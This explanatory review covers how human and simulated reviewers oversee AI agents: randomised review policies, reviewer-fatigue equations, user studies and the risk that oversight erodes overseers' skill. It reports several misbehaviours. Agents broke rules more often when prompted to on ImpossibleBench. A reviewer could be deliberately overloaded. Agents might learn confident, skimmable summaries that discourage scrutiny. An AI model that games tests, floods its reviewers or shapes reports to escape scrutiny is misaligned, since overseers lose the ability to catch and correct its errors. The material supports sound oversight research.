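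In a third experiment, on the coding benchmark ImpossibleBench, messages sent at random urging an agent to break its rules increased violations, especially when most of its tests were already passing.

The paper's introduction mentions decisions where review may harm performance, but the text gives no figure for a clear case. The closest is the tool that converts seconds into hours and minutes, where the intervals for GPT-5 nano include both large losses and large gains. Vasudev and colleagues found much stronger evidence of harm for their critic, which, unlike GPT-6 Luna, couldn't supply a better call. A group average can also hide harm, since review that rescues some cancellations and spoils others may still have a positive average effect.

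### Estimated gains compared with direct runs

In the Retail experiment, the researchers tested whether the estimated policy gains were right. They took nine policies for GPT-5 nano, each of which reviews one kind of call, and ran every policy live on 456 runs. They then compared the results with the estimates from the 2,280 coin-toss runs.

Both methods estimated a positive gain for all nine policies, and their 95% intervals overlapped for each one. Overlap is weak evidence that the methods agree. If the agent succeeds about half the time and the never-review baseline also has 456 runs, a direct estimate has a margin of error of about 6.5 points, and two intervals of that width overlap even if the estimates are 12 points apart. The direct estimate also fell inside the model-based interval for eight of the nine policies, which is more informative. If both methods were sound and about equally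 precise, one or two misses in nine would be normal.

The nine positive gains are also weaker evidence than they look, because all nine are measured against the same never-review runs. If those runs went badly by chance, every direct gain would be too high.

The nine policies depend only on the type of call. The comparison doesn't include a rule such as "review any change to the database after an earlier error", which relies more heavily on how the model treats history. It also doesn't cover Claude Haiku 5.5 or ToolSandbox. For those two, the researchers chose the structure of the model after looking at diagnostics from the data, and the intervals leave out the uncertainty from that choice.

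Sawarni and colleagues say their method takes significantly fewer runs than direct simulation. Simulating nine policies directly at 456 runs each takes 4,104 runs, or 4,560 if the baseline needs its own 456. The coin-toss data took 2,280 runs, as many as five policies would need. Comparing only two or three policies directly therefore takes fewer runs than the coin-toss method, and it needs no model of the effects. For the 49 groups in ToolSandbox, direct simulation at the same rate would take more than 22,000 runs, while the researchers used 3,096 for each agent.

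However, counting runs leaves out the reviewer's work. The reviewer checks half of all proposals in a coin-toss run, while a policy that covers one rare kind of call requires very few reviews. The saving in money could therefore be smaller than the saving in runs, or larger if the direct comparison includes policies that review most calls.

### Rare calls, stronger agents and human reviewers

If an agent seldom proposes a type of call, the experiment can't precisely estimate the effect of reviewing it. Claude Haiku 5.5 never used the tool for converting seconds, so the effect of reviewing those calls is unknown. To halve the width of the interval around an estimate, an evaluator needs about four times as many decisions of that kind. The shortage of data is a problem for oversight because a shop may care most about rare, expensive calls, such as a very large refund. Writing extra tasks that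 lead to those calls would help, although the average effect would then describe the new mix of tasks.

The intervals may also be too narrow for a claim about new tasks, because their calculation assumes that all runs are independent, even though each Retail task appears ten times and half of the tasks are variants of the others.

The agents were small models, tested on benchmarks that stronger models may already have mastered. A better agent makes fewer mistakes, so review might add less, but the remaining mistakes might also be of a kind that review handles differently. The reviewer was also a newer model than GPT-5 nano and used far more reasoning effort, so part of the gain presumably comes from letting a more capable model make the decision.

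A clerk might do better than GPT-6 Luna in some respects, since a clerk could open the order and check it, but a clerk takes longer and has other work to do. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, caution that the tools evaluators use to inspect agents are fallible and need evaluation themselves. The design would work with human reviewers, but at ten proposals per run, 2,280 runs would require about 11,400 reviews.

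### Tossing the coin with real customers

Randomly skipping reviews harms nobody in a simulated shop, but in a real one it would let through some wrong refunds and cancellations that a clerk would have stopped. The affected customers wouldn't know they were part of an experiment. The usual justification for a randomised trial is that nobody yet knows which option is better. That could well be true of reviewing order look-ups, but hardly of reviewing large payments.

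If the shop doesn't review any refunds now, it can add reviews at random without taking away a check that customers already had. If it reviews every refund, it has to skip some reviews at random. It could keep reviewing all refunds above a certain amount, but then it would have no unreviewed large refunds to compare and couldn't estimate the effect of reviewing them.

A less drastic option is to review more than half of the calls. The method works with any known probability strictly between 0 and 1, so the shop could review 90% of calls and skip 10%. Fewer mistakes would get through per hundred calls, but the small unreviewed group would make the comparison less precise. Estimating the effect of one review when later reviews are also assigned at random would take about 2.8 times as many decisions as with a fair coin to reach the same precision. The shop would still skip almost half as many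 reviews in total, about 28 in 280 decisions instead of 50 in 100.

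## Simulating a reviewer who makes mistakes and tires

An evaluator who can't pay people for thousands of reviews, or can't let wrong refunds through for an experiment, can simulate the reviewer. The simplest example is READY's clinician, who has a 90% chance of being right on any case. The model supervisors in ReplayRCA are more elaborate. Simulation lets the evaluator compare many policies without paying for more human reviews. But the evaluator has to decide how good the simulated reviewer is, and that decision can determine which policy looks best.

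### Fixed error rates and scripted teachers

To simulate a reviewer with a fixed success probability, the software needs only that number and makes a random draw for each case. This leaves out the difficulty of the case, the reviewer's workload and any tendency to make the same mistakes as the agent.

Difficulty matters because a good policy sends the reviewer the hard cases. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people who judged sentences without help were right 69.3% of the time on cases where a model had low confidence, compared with 60% for the model. People also copy a model's mistakes. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw a model's two best guesses on questions where it had low confidence, and when the model was wrong they adopted its suggestion 61% of the time. Similarly, a clerk who sees an agent propose a £24 refund for a plausible reason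 may accept that reason and approve the refund.

Researchers who train robots ran into this problem some years ago. In their experiments, a program learns to walk or press a button from a teacher who watches two short clips of its attempts and picks the better one. Early tests used a simulated teacher that always picked the clip with the higher true score. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, called this unrealistic and added five flawed teachers. One picks the wrong clip 10% of the time, however obvious the answer. Another errs mostly on close calls and prefers clip i to clip j with probability

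P(i ≻ j) = exp(βSᵢ) / [exp(βSᵢ) + exp(βSⱼ)],

where S is a clip's total score and β sets how consistent the teacher is. With β = 1, the value in B-Pref, this teacher picks a clip that is one point better 73% of the time and a clip that is three points better 95% of the time. The other three teachers give more weight to the end of a clip, refuse to compare two bad clips, or call similar clips equal.

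The two learning methods in the study often did badly with teachers that gave wrong answers. On a hard walking task, however, teachers that skipped some pairs or called them equal helped more than one that always gave the right answer. Lee and colleagues caution that perhaps none of their teachers exactly matches a real person, but later work such as *RIME* (2024) still uses them. All of these teachers need the true score of every clip, which is available for a simulated robot but not in a real shop.

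### Written rules and prompted language models

An evaluator can also write rules that determine when the reviewer approves a request. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) does this in a test environment called Proactivity-Gym. A fixed program approves, declines or postpones each request, depending on the requested actions, the time, the simulated person's character and earlier decisions, and the current level of trust. A language model then words the reply, but it can't grant a permission that the program refused.

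The simulated person also has a schedule. While asleep or otherwise unavailable, they receive no messages and decide no requests, so an agent that proposes a refund at 3 a.m. has to manage without an answer. Modeling the reviewer as a fixed success probability leaves this out. Written rules have drawbacks too. They have to anticipate every kind of request, and a reviewer who follows them exactly never misreads a request, as a real reviewer might.

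A language model prompted to play the reviewer can respond to requests that nobody anticipated. The evaluator has to describe the reviewer's role, knowledge and tolerance for risk, and give the model whatever the real reviewer would see. The model answers in seconds and doesn't get tired, and its mistakes may differ from those a person would make.

*TellOnce* (2026) compared a simulated user, designed to correct a coding agent, with five AI researchers at 790 moments in their work. At the 357 moments when the researchers had made a correction, the simulated correction captured the researcher's preference 66.8% of the time. These moments made up 45% of the sample, presumably a far higher share than in ordinary work. If real corrections are rare, even a small tendency to speak up at the wrong moment would fill a simulation with corrections that no person would make.

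### Models fitted to people's decisions

An evaluator with enough recordings of reviewers at work can fit a model to their decisions. The recordings have to include many interventions, and the model may apply only to similar people and tasks.

Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people doing 400 web tasks with an agent. They trained language models to predict at each step whether the person would intervene. The abstract reports a 61.4–63.4% gain in accuracy over the untrained models, but those models were very poor. The best trained model was right at 85.3% of steps. A rule that always predicts no intervention gets exactly the same score, because people intervened at only about one step in seven.

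The F1 score is more informative here. It combines the share of predicted interventions that were real with the share of real ones that the model predicted. The best model scored 0.302, and a rule that predicts an intervention at every step scored 0.257. The participants also differed a lot: some hardly intervened, some took over late and kept control, and others made short corrections and handed the task back. A simulated reviewer based on their average behavior might therefore not resemble any of them.

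A reviewer model with poor predictions can still be good enough to compare methods. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded eight people as they supervised a simulated robot arm during training. The people tended to step in when the robot had stopped making progress, not in response to a single bad move. The researchers therefore modelled the probability of intervening as

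g = α if V(s_t) − V(s_{t−k}) < δ, and β otherwise,

where V(s) measures how close the robot is to success in state s. The model looks back k steps and uses the probability α if progress has been below δ. On held-out data, only 17.5% of the interventions it predicted were real, and it predicted 60.6% of the real ones. A model that reacts to single bad moves did worse, at 11.4% and 44.9%. These figures may flatter the fitted model, since the researchers describe both the data for tuning it and the data for testing it as held-out.

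They then ranked six learning methods by how well robots performed after training with each simulated reviewer, and again after training with four real people. Of the simulated reviewers, only the progress model gave the same ranking as the people. One method, HG-DAgger, looked better than it should when the simulated reviewer reacted to single bad moves.

This is one ranking on two tasks, and two of the six methods were versions of the researchers' own. The model also needs V, which Teegavarapu and colleagues took from robots they had already trained to do the tasks well. For a refund agent, an evaluator would first need a way to score how close an unfinished case is to a correct outcome.

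### Turan's approval gate

In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), Turan, an independent researcher, simulates a reviewer who, unlike the previous ones, gets worse as the workload grows. The reviewer oversees a coding agent that can run commands, edit files and deploy software. A program called a guard gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the rest. Actions that score below a threshold θ run automatically, and all others wait for a person to approve or reject them.

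Turan considers choosing θ the difficult part and objects to two assumptions people make when evaluating it. One is that every action has a correct risk label. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes and label 125 actions as safe, needing approval or blocked. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. The three reviewers' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Real people might agree more or less.

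The other assumption is that the reviewer is perfect and always available. If that were true, there would be little reason to limit how many actions go to review. Turan assigns a penalty of 50 points for letting a blocked action through and 1 point for sending a safe action to review. The test set has only 42 safe actions, so letting one blocked action through adds a larger penalty than reviewing all of them. With a perfect reviewer and scores from Claude Haiku, the policy with the lowest penalty sends everything to the person. But each review uses up some of the reviewer's attention, so the policy affects how well they handle later actions.

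### The fatigue equation and the inverted U

Turan gives the probability that the reviewer catches a dangerous action as

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C)),

where ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With C = 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 reviews, half of the dangerous actions by the 50th review, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

The simulation runs with different thresholds and records the share of dangerous actions that get through, either because the guard allows them or because the tired reviewer approves them.

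| Capacity C | Share of actions reviewed at the best threshold | Danger that gets through at the best threshold | Danger that gets through if everything goes to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In Turan's model, safety first rises and then falls as the share of reviewed actions grows. Turan says that this result follows directly from the assumed fatigue, that nobody has fitted the equation to people, and that the result motivates a human study. Turan adds that someone could overload a reviewer on purpose.

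The inverted U depends on the order of the reviews as well as on fatigue. An extra review does harm only by leaving the reviewer more tired for a dangerous action that comes later. If the reviewer could review the riskiest actions first, reviewing the rest afterwards could only catch more. This is impossible with a single agent that pauses at each request, but a reviewer with requests from many agents could sort them by risk.

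The order of the actions probably affected Turan's figures too. If the dangerous actions were spread evenly through the list, the equation predicts that about 61%, 52% and 36% of them would get through under full review, which is 3 to 8 percentage points lower than the table shows. The dangerous actions therefore probably came somewhat late in the list.

The mix of actions is also unusual. Turan counts 83 of the 125 as dangerous, so it isn't surprising that the best policy reviews about two-thirds of all actions. In ordinary use the dangerous share would surely be much lower. And 52 of the 83 only need approval. A careful reviewer might well allow one of these, such as a command that discards unsaved work, but the simulation counts a tired reviewer's approval of it as a failure, just like approval of an action that should never run.

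The fresh reviewer in the equation always agrees with labels that Turan assigned alone. The majority vote of the three simulated reviewers matched those labels only 74% of the time. Turan acknowledges that real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh, so more danger would get through than the table shows.

### A gentler fatigue curve

Turan credits the idea of a tiring reviewer to Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. Their method, FALCON, divides a series of images between a classifier and a simulated expert. The expert's accuracy first rises from a starting level to a peak, w_peak, as the expert warms up. It then falls along an S-shaped curve towards a minimum, w_base:

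w(ρ) = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + exp[k(ρ − ρ̄L)]).

Here ρ is the number of images the expert has classified, L is the length of the session, ρ̄ is the point in the session where the decline is half complete, and k is the steepness of the decline. Images that the classifier handles don't tire the expert, and the expert begins each new session as if after a night's rest.

In one of the paper's example curves, an expert's accuracy peaks at 100% and never falls below 70%. In a session of 100 images, this expert is still right about the 60th image 73% of the time. Turan's reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches only 30% of dangerous actions at that point.

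Zhang and colleagues base the general shape on psychological research but choose the parameters from ranges. Their simulated expert is equally accurate on easy and hard images and picks at random among the wrong answers when mistaken. The simulation therefore leaves out the tendency of people and models to fail on the same cases.

### Fifty reviews or four hundred

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful. A selective policy sends 50 actions to a reviewer, including 14 harmful ones. A broad policy sends 400, including 19 harmful ones. If the reviewer detects 95% of the harmful actions they see under the selective policy and 60% under the broad one, they catch on average 14 × 0.95 = 13.3 harmful actions under the selective policy and 19 × 0.60 = 11.4 under the broad one.

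The ranking depends on the two detection rates. If the rate under the broad policy is 70%, both policies catch 13.3. At 80%, the broad policy catches more, with 15.2. It also catches slightly more if its rate stays at 60% and the rate under the selective policy drops to 80%, because 19 × 0.60 is 11.4 and 14 × 0.80 is 11.2. The broad policy catches more whenever its detection rate is more than 14/19, or about 74%, of the rate under the selective policy. To choose between the policies, an evaluator therefore needs to know how much detection drops as the workload grows, but not the exact value of either rate.

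Published fatigue curves give different estimates of this drop. The table uses Turan's equation with a capacity of 50 and the FALCON paper's three example curves scaled to a session of 100 cases. It treats the expert's accuracy as a detection rate and assumes harmful actions are spread evenly among the reviews.

| Fatigue curve | Average detection, 50 reviews | Average detection, 400 reviews | Caught with 50 reviews | Caught with 400 reviews |
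|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turan, minimum 20% | 100% | 34% | 14.0 | 6.4 |
| FALCON, minimum 50% | 88% | 56% | 12.3 | 10.6 |
| FALCON, minimum 60% | 88% | 64% | 12.4 | 12.2 |
| FALCON, minimum 70% | 91% | 73% | 12.7 | 13.8 |

The minimum matters most, because the reviewer spends most of the 400 reviews near it. It is also the part of the curve an evaluator is least likely to have measured, because measuring it would mean making people review until they did badly. In Turan's equation, the broad policy does better only if the reviewer's capacity is above about 249 reviews.

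Rest could also change the result. Turan's equation includes the number of reviews but not the time over which they happen, so 400 reviews in a day have the same effect as 400 in a month. If the reviewer did 40 a day, had a capacity of 50 and recovered overnight, the broad policy would catch all 19 harmful actions.

Time also limits how many requests one person can review. At two minutes per review, the selective policy takes an hour and 40 minutes and the broad one takes over 13 hours. A realistic simulation would therefore put requests in a queue and specify what the agent does while it waits. It would need to include when requests arrive, how long each review takes and the reviewer's working hours. Neither Turan's equation nor FALCON's includes any of these.

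### Evidence on how reviewers tire

Psychologists call the expected decline a vigilance decrement. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) describes it as a fall in sensitivity or a rise in specificity with time on task. A tired person may miss more targets but may also raise fewer false alarms, and Turan's equation includes only the misses.

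The decline doesn't always occur. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, 360 experts read the mammograms of more than a million women, and their cancer detection rate did not change over the course of 200 women's mammograms without a break. Under Turan's equation with a capacity of 50, detection would fall to 20% by the 90th. Other evidence on mammograms is mixed. *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance* found that reading in uninterrupted batches led to fewer women being called back without affecting cancer detection, but a recent study found a drop in sensitivity. Experts with years of training may also stay more alert than a programmer who approves routine commands, so an evaluator can't simply use a curve from radiology.

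Reviewers of agents' work seem to change over months as well as within a day. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. Between the earlier and later half of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the median time from proposal to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments as they gained experience.

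Yu and colleagues think that habit and a growing workload explain this best. But they had no measure of code quality, and if the agents had improved, more approvals and fewer comments would be reasonable. An evaluator can't turn the rise in approvals into an error rate without knowing which approvals were wrong. If habit is the cause, a simulation in which the reviewer recovers fully every night would miss it.

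People can also stop reviewing altogether, which none of the smooth curves allow for. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on a mode that approves every action automatically, which some users do to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. The reports don't show how common this is among all users. But if the broad policy's 400 requests led a reviewer to turn on automatic approval halfway through, the policy would catch none of the later harmful actions.

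## People supervising live agents

In a simulation, the designer decides how many errors the reviewer misses. Experiments with real people can measure this, as well as how often reviewers spoil good work, but the experiments are slow and expensive, so most cover few people and few tasks.

For the refund agent, researchers might recruit forty clerks and give each the same thirty cases. The researchers have to decide what a clerk sees, such as the proposed refund alone or the whole history, and whether the clerk may act only when the agent asks, before certain actions, or at any time. Other clerks work under a different policy for comparison. To estimate the policy gain, the researchers also need to run the agent on the same cases without a clerk.

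The success rate alone doesn't show which mistakes a clerk made. The clerk may let a wrong refund through or needlessly change a correct one. To count these mistakes, researchers must know the right answer for each action, so they usually prepare the cases in advance or plant errors. They should also time the clerk, because the agent saves the shop no time if checking a refund takes as long as issuing one.

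### Editing plans and checking actions

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) divided 248 online participants among four groups. An agent running on GPT-3.5, an older model, wrote a plan for a task and then carried out the plan step by step in a simulation. One group could edit the plan, another could check each action, a third could do both, and the last could do neither. Participants who checked actions could approve an action, send the agent feedback or specify a different action.

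All participants worked on the same six tasks. The researchers chose three where the agent's plan was flawed and three where it was correct. The table gives the percentage of participants in each group whose task ended with the right result.

| Task | Agent's plan | Neither | Checks actions | Edits plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 0 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 78 | 72 | 66 | 75 |
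| TV repair booking | Flawed | 44 | 42 | 36 | 52 |
| Alarm | Correct | 95 | 89 | 75 | 82 |
| Flight booking | Correct | 98 | 91 | 92 | 90 |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 6 | 23 | 3 | 22 |
| Average | | 54 | 53 | 47 | 56 |

Full supervision raised the average success rate by about 2 points. A rough calculation from the published spread of scores gives a 95% interval of −4 to +8 points for these six tasks. Supervision raised success by 13 and 16 points on the two tasks that the agent almost always failed alone, but lowered it by 13 and 8 points on the two it almost always completed. Writer's critic showed a similar pattern.

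In the currency task, the agent could carry out only one action per step, but its plan put two transactions into one step, so it always missed one. Participants who could edit the plan could help by splitting the step. In the trip task, the plan was correct, but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. Even when participants checked every action, more than three-quarters of the trips ended up wrong.

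Needless edits did measurable harm. The researchers rated plans from 1 to 5, and the three correct plans started at 5. After participants edited these plans, the average ratings fell to between 4.3 and 4.8. On the alarm task, the drop in success among people who could edit the plan was statistically significant.

To measure missed errors, He and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. Among participants who couldn't edit the plan, about 87% trusted the flawed plans on average, and about 87% trusted the correct ones, so their trust didn't distinguish good plans from bad ones. However, the figure for flawed plans overstates the number of missed errors, because a flawed plan could still work. The agent completed the credit card payment 78% of the time without help, so trusting that plan was often reasonable. The currency plan is a better test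 because it never worked unedited, and about 84% of these participants trusted it.

Supervision also took effort. Participants who edited plans reported more mental demand and frustration, and the researchers paid those who supervised both stages for ten minutes more than the expected thirty.

To study the effect of checking actions, the researchers dropped the cases in which a participant had made the plan worse, which raised the average for full supervision from 56% to 58%. A comparison with the unsupervised agent should use the 56% average, which includes every case, because the 58% average overstates the gain by leaving out some of the harm that supervision caused.

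### Working alongside the agent

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) let people step in whenever they liked, whereas participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* could act only at set points. In 150 sessions, 99 people worked with an agent based on GPT-4o, with 50 sessions for each of three tasks: planning a trip, writing the related-work section of a research paper and analyzing data tables. The person and the agent shared a workspace and a chat, and neither had to wait for the other. Between 21% and 32% of people's actions were direct changes to the workspace, and most of the rest were messages.

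At the end, each participant compared the joint result with one an autonomous agent produced from the original request. They preferred the joint result in 86% of the travel sessions, 74% of the data sessions and 66% of the writing sessions. The 95% interval for writing runs from 53% to 79%, so the advantage there could be small.

These win rates don't measure how well a reviewer catches errors. The participants had helped make one of the two results, probably recognized it, and may have favored it for that reason. The autonomous agent also received only the original request, while the supervised agent learned more about what the person wanted during the task. A more detailed request might therefore have produced some of the gain without supervision.

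A smaller experiment changed only the rule for when a person may act. Professional travel planners and data analysts used two versions of the same agent, one that let them act at any time and one that made them take turns. In each of the two tasks, participants preferred being able to act at any time in 14 of 20 comparisons. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 12% of the time in one task, but only about 2% of the time when the two tasks are pooled. The quality of the results barely differed, at 0.84 and 0.81 out of 1 for travel planning and 0.81 and 0.79 for data analysis. The experiment therefore gives better evidence that people liked acting freely than that it improved their work.

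Shao and colleagues also ran the three tasks with a language model in place of the person. With GPT-4o as the agent, their best collaborative design finished 73.5% of the simulated travel plans within the step limit, compared with 87.3% for the autonomous agent. Its finished plans scored higher, 0.667 against 0.591, and the researchers conclude that collaboration improves quality among completed tasks. But those scores leave out the unfinished plans, which are of little use to a customer. If an unfinished plan scores 0, the autonomous agent does better, averaging 0.52 against 0.49 for the collaborative design. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the agent, collaboration still scores higher by this measure, 0.64 to 0.57.

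Real people completed every session because they made sure the agent finished the task. The simulation therefore underestimated the completion rate, although agents failed in broadly similar ways in both settings. Poor communication was the most common failure, occurring in 65% of real sessions and 80% of simulated ones. Agents overlooked limits of their tools or workspace in 28% of real sessions but 13% of simulated ones, so a developer who relied on the simulation would have underestimated that problem.

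### When the agent decides to ask

People can't watch every agent all the time, so some systems rely on the agent to ask for help. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft system in which a person can edit the plan, take over the browser, answer the agent's questions and approve risky actions. Developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. "Always" actions need approval, "never" actions run without it, and a language model decides whether "maybe" actions need it.

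One study measured how much help improved an agent's success on 162 tasks from GAIA, with language models playing the person. The agent, based on GPT-4o, succeeded on 30.3% of tasks alone and 42.6% with a stronger model as the helper. When the helper was a second copy of GPT-4o that had a human-written solution plan for each task, the agent succeeded on 51.9%.

The agent gained 21.6 points with the well-informed helper but asked it for help in only 10% of tasks, which Mozannar and colleagues present as evidence that light human feedback can be valuable. Even if every request had turned a failure into a success, requests would explain less than half of the gain. The rest must have come from other sources, such as the helper's comments on the agent's plan before work began and the final answers the helper gave in 18% of tasks, when the agent had none. A real user would rarely have a written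 solution to the task, and reviewing every plan takes time even if the agent never asks a question.

The researchers also watched 12 people use Magentic-UI for an hour. The participants supervised three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and comparing aquarium ticket prices. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether supervision improved the results, but it does show why errors got through. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes and decided that was good enough. Another saw that it was taking ticket prices from an unofficial site and trusted the result anyway. Clearer displays wouldn't help people who have already noticed the problem, and an experiment that records only the final answer would wrongly count them as having missed it.

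Participants also disagreed about how often the agent should interrupt them. Six thought it was unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, while two preferred to approve more actions than strictly necessary. Four wanted a third option besides approving or rejecting an action.

### Learning when to request a takeover

In Magentic-UI, written instructions tell the agent when to ask for help. *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy* (Xue, An and Yan) instead trains a second program, called the gating agent, to decide. The method, AGSA, is for agents that control a simulated robot or car and are not language models. The gating agent monitors the first agent and can hand control to a person for four steps at a time.

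After each request, the person judges whether the takeover was warranted and whether it went better than the previous one. The gating agent learns from a reward that combines the two judgments:

r_g = I(s) + λ Σ r_ψ

Here I(s) is the verdict on the request, r_ψ is a model's estimate, learned from the comparisons, of how good each action was, and λ sets their relative weight. From these rewards, the program estimates the long-term values of asking for help and of carrying on, and it requests help when asking has the higher value. The driving agent gets a penalty of −1 for an action that leads directly to a takeover, so it learns to avoid situations that require one.

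The researchers first used trained control programs to simulate people of low, medium and high skill in three robot movement tasks. They then recruited students with little or no experience of the driving simulator and added random delays to the controls so the students would make mistakes. The table compares AGSA with two methods in which the student must watch throughout and decide when to take over. The students rated attention and stress out of 5, and lower is better.

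| Method | Share of steps requiring the student | Safety violations in training | Later success of the agent alone | Attention needed | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 100% | 64 | 17% | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| RLIF | 100% | 63 | 19% | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| AGSA | 39.5% | 51 | 40% | 1.6 | 2.0 |

AGSA did best on every measure here, although the performance figures are averages of only three training runs per method. The success rates come from tests on new roads with no student present, so they measure how much the agent learned from being supervised, not policy gain. The violations during training are more relevant to a live supervisor, because the student could still take control then.

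The simulated and real experiments can't confirm each other because they used different tasks. In a simulated walking task, RLIF scored almost as well as AGSA on average, 92 against 94. When students supervised a driving task, RLIF's agent succeeded less than half as often as AGSA's. Either the use of real people or the change of task could explain this. To separate the two, the researchers would have to run the driving task with simulated participants.

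### Whether supervising agents makes people worse at it

AGSA's designers count it as a success that students could pay less attention, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) treats less attention as a warning sign. It argues that the design of current agents weakens the abilities a supervisor needs ("oversight degrades the overseer"). The paper reviews other research and contains no new experiment.

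In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a paradox of automation. The more a machine does, the less its operator practices and the less the operator knows about the current situation, yet the operator is needed most when something unusual goes wrong. Agents make supervision harder because they produce long records faster than people can read them and request approval so often that people stop reading the requests. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

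They also describe a feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Users would then examine the work even less.

There is stronger evidence that people supervise agents badly than that supervising makes them worse. *Plan-Then-Execute* shows that people trust flawed plans, but its participants were using that agent for the first time, in a session planned to last half an hour, so their failures can't come from skills lost over months of using it. People with more experience of automatic assistants were slightly worse at judging whether the agent had succeeded (a correlation of −0.20). This fits the claim that supervising makes people worse, but people who trust machines easily may also use more of them.

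Some of the other evidence comes from tasks other than checking an agent's actions. For example, one study that Mitchell and colleagues cite found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The mammogram readers described above kept detecting cancer at the same rate through long batches, which is evidence against a general decline. Although AGSA's students could relax between requests, training with AGSA had the fewest safety violations. Those sessions lasted at most thirty minutes, too short to reveal a loss of skill.

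Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise in real time. This is a good reason to think that agents are harder to supervise, but it doesn't show that people can't improve with practice. A second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people seldom study explanations closely and may trust a wrong answer more because it comes with one. A third objection is that well-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary, to which they reply that such agents don't exist yet and that training on users' preferences can reward outputs that discourage scrutiny.

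An experiment could directly test the central claim that supervising agents erodes people's skill. Researchers could randomly assign some people to supervise an agent for several months and others to do the same work by hand, then have both groups look for the same planted errors. If the supervisors found fewer, the loss of skill would be real. A third group could supervise an agent but regularly do the task unaided, one of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose, to see whether this practice prevents the loss.

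### What usage logs leave out

Developers can count how often their users approve or interrupt an agent, which gives them far more data than any experiment. But users choose when to interrupt, so developers can't tell from the logs what the interruption achieved.

Suppose users interrupted 200 of the 1,000 runs in a log, and 50% of those succeeded, compared with 80% of the other 800. The 30-point gap may exist only because users interrupted runs that were already in trouble. The effect of interrupting depends on how the 200 runs would have ended without it, and the log doesn't contain that information.

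| Success of the 200 runs if left alone | Effect on those runs | Effect on all 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | +20 points | +4 points |
| 50% | None | None |
| 70% | −20 points | −4 points |

Data from Magentic-UI's developers show how such a bias could arise. When the agent worked alone on a set of web tasks, its successful runs took a median of 114 seconds and its failed runs 237 seconds. If impatient users had interrupted every run that lasted more than 237 seconds, they would have interrupted half of the failures and a smaller share of the successes. The interrupted runs would have had a lower success rate than the others even if the interruptions changed nothing. Impatience was a common motive in the study with 12 people. Eight stepped in because the agent was slow and seven because they thought it had made a mistake, while others wanted to enter private information themselves or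 look around a website.

Comparing runs of the same task that have lasted equally long would remove only part of the bias, because a user may react to something the log doesn't record, such as a price that looks wrong to someone who knows the shop. Randomly choosing which actions users must review solves this problem, as Sawarni and colleagues did with a model as the reviewer. With people, such an experiment measures the effect of requiring a review, since some will click "approve" without reading.

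Approval rates are just as hard to interpret. If an agent proposes 1,000 actions and 50 are wrong, a careful user who rejects exactly those 50 has an approval rate of 95%. So does a careless user who rejects 50 at random and lets through about 47 or 48 of the wrong ones. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same. This could mean that the user has stopped reading, or that they have become quicker with practice. They also suggest planting known errors in the agent's output, which would distinguish the careful user from the careless one. The planted errors have to be as subtle as the agent's own and about as rare, or users may catch them more often than they catch real mistakes.

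## Simulated users compared with real people

Most tests of how well language models stand in for people have used simulated users, which play a customer who makes requests and answers questions. A reviewer has a different task, judging the agent's work, so the results apply to simulated reviewers only by analogy.

### Rejecting an agent's plan

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly comparing simulated reviewers with real ones. In its tasks, an agent plans things such as delivery routes or nurses' shifts from incomplete records. An operator knows facts missing from the records, for example that one vehicle must be back by 10:00. The operator answers the agent's questions and then accepts or rejects its plan, and the agent may revise a rejected plan twice. Nineteen people played the operator in 79 sessions on 22 tasks, and a prompted language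 model played the same role three times per task.

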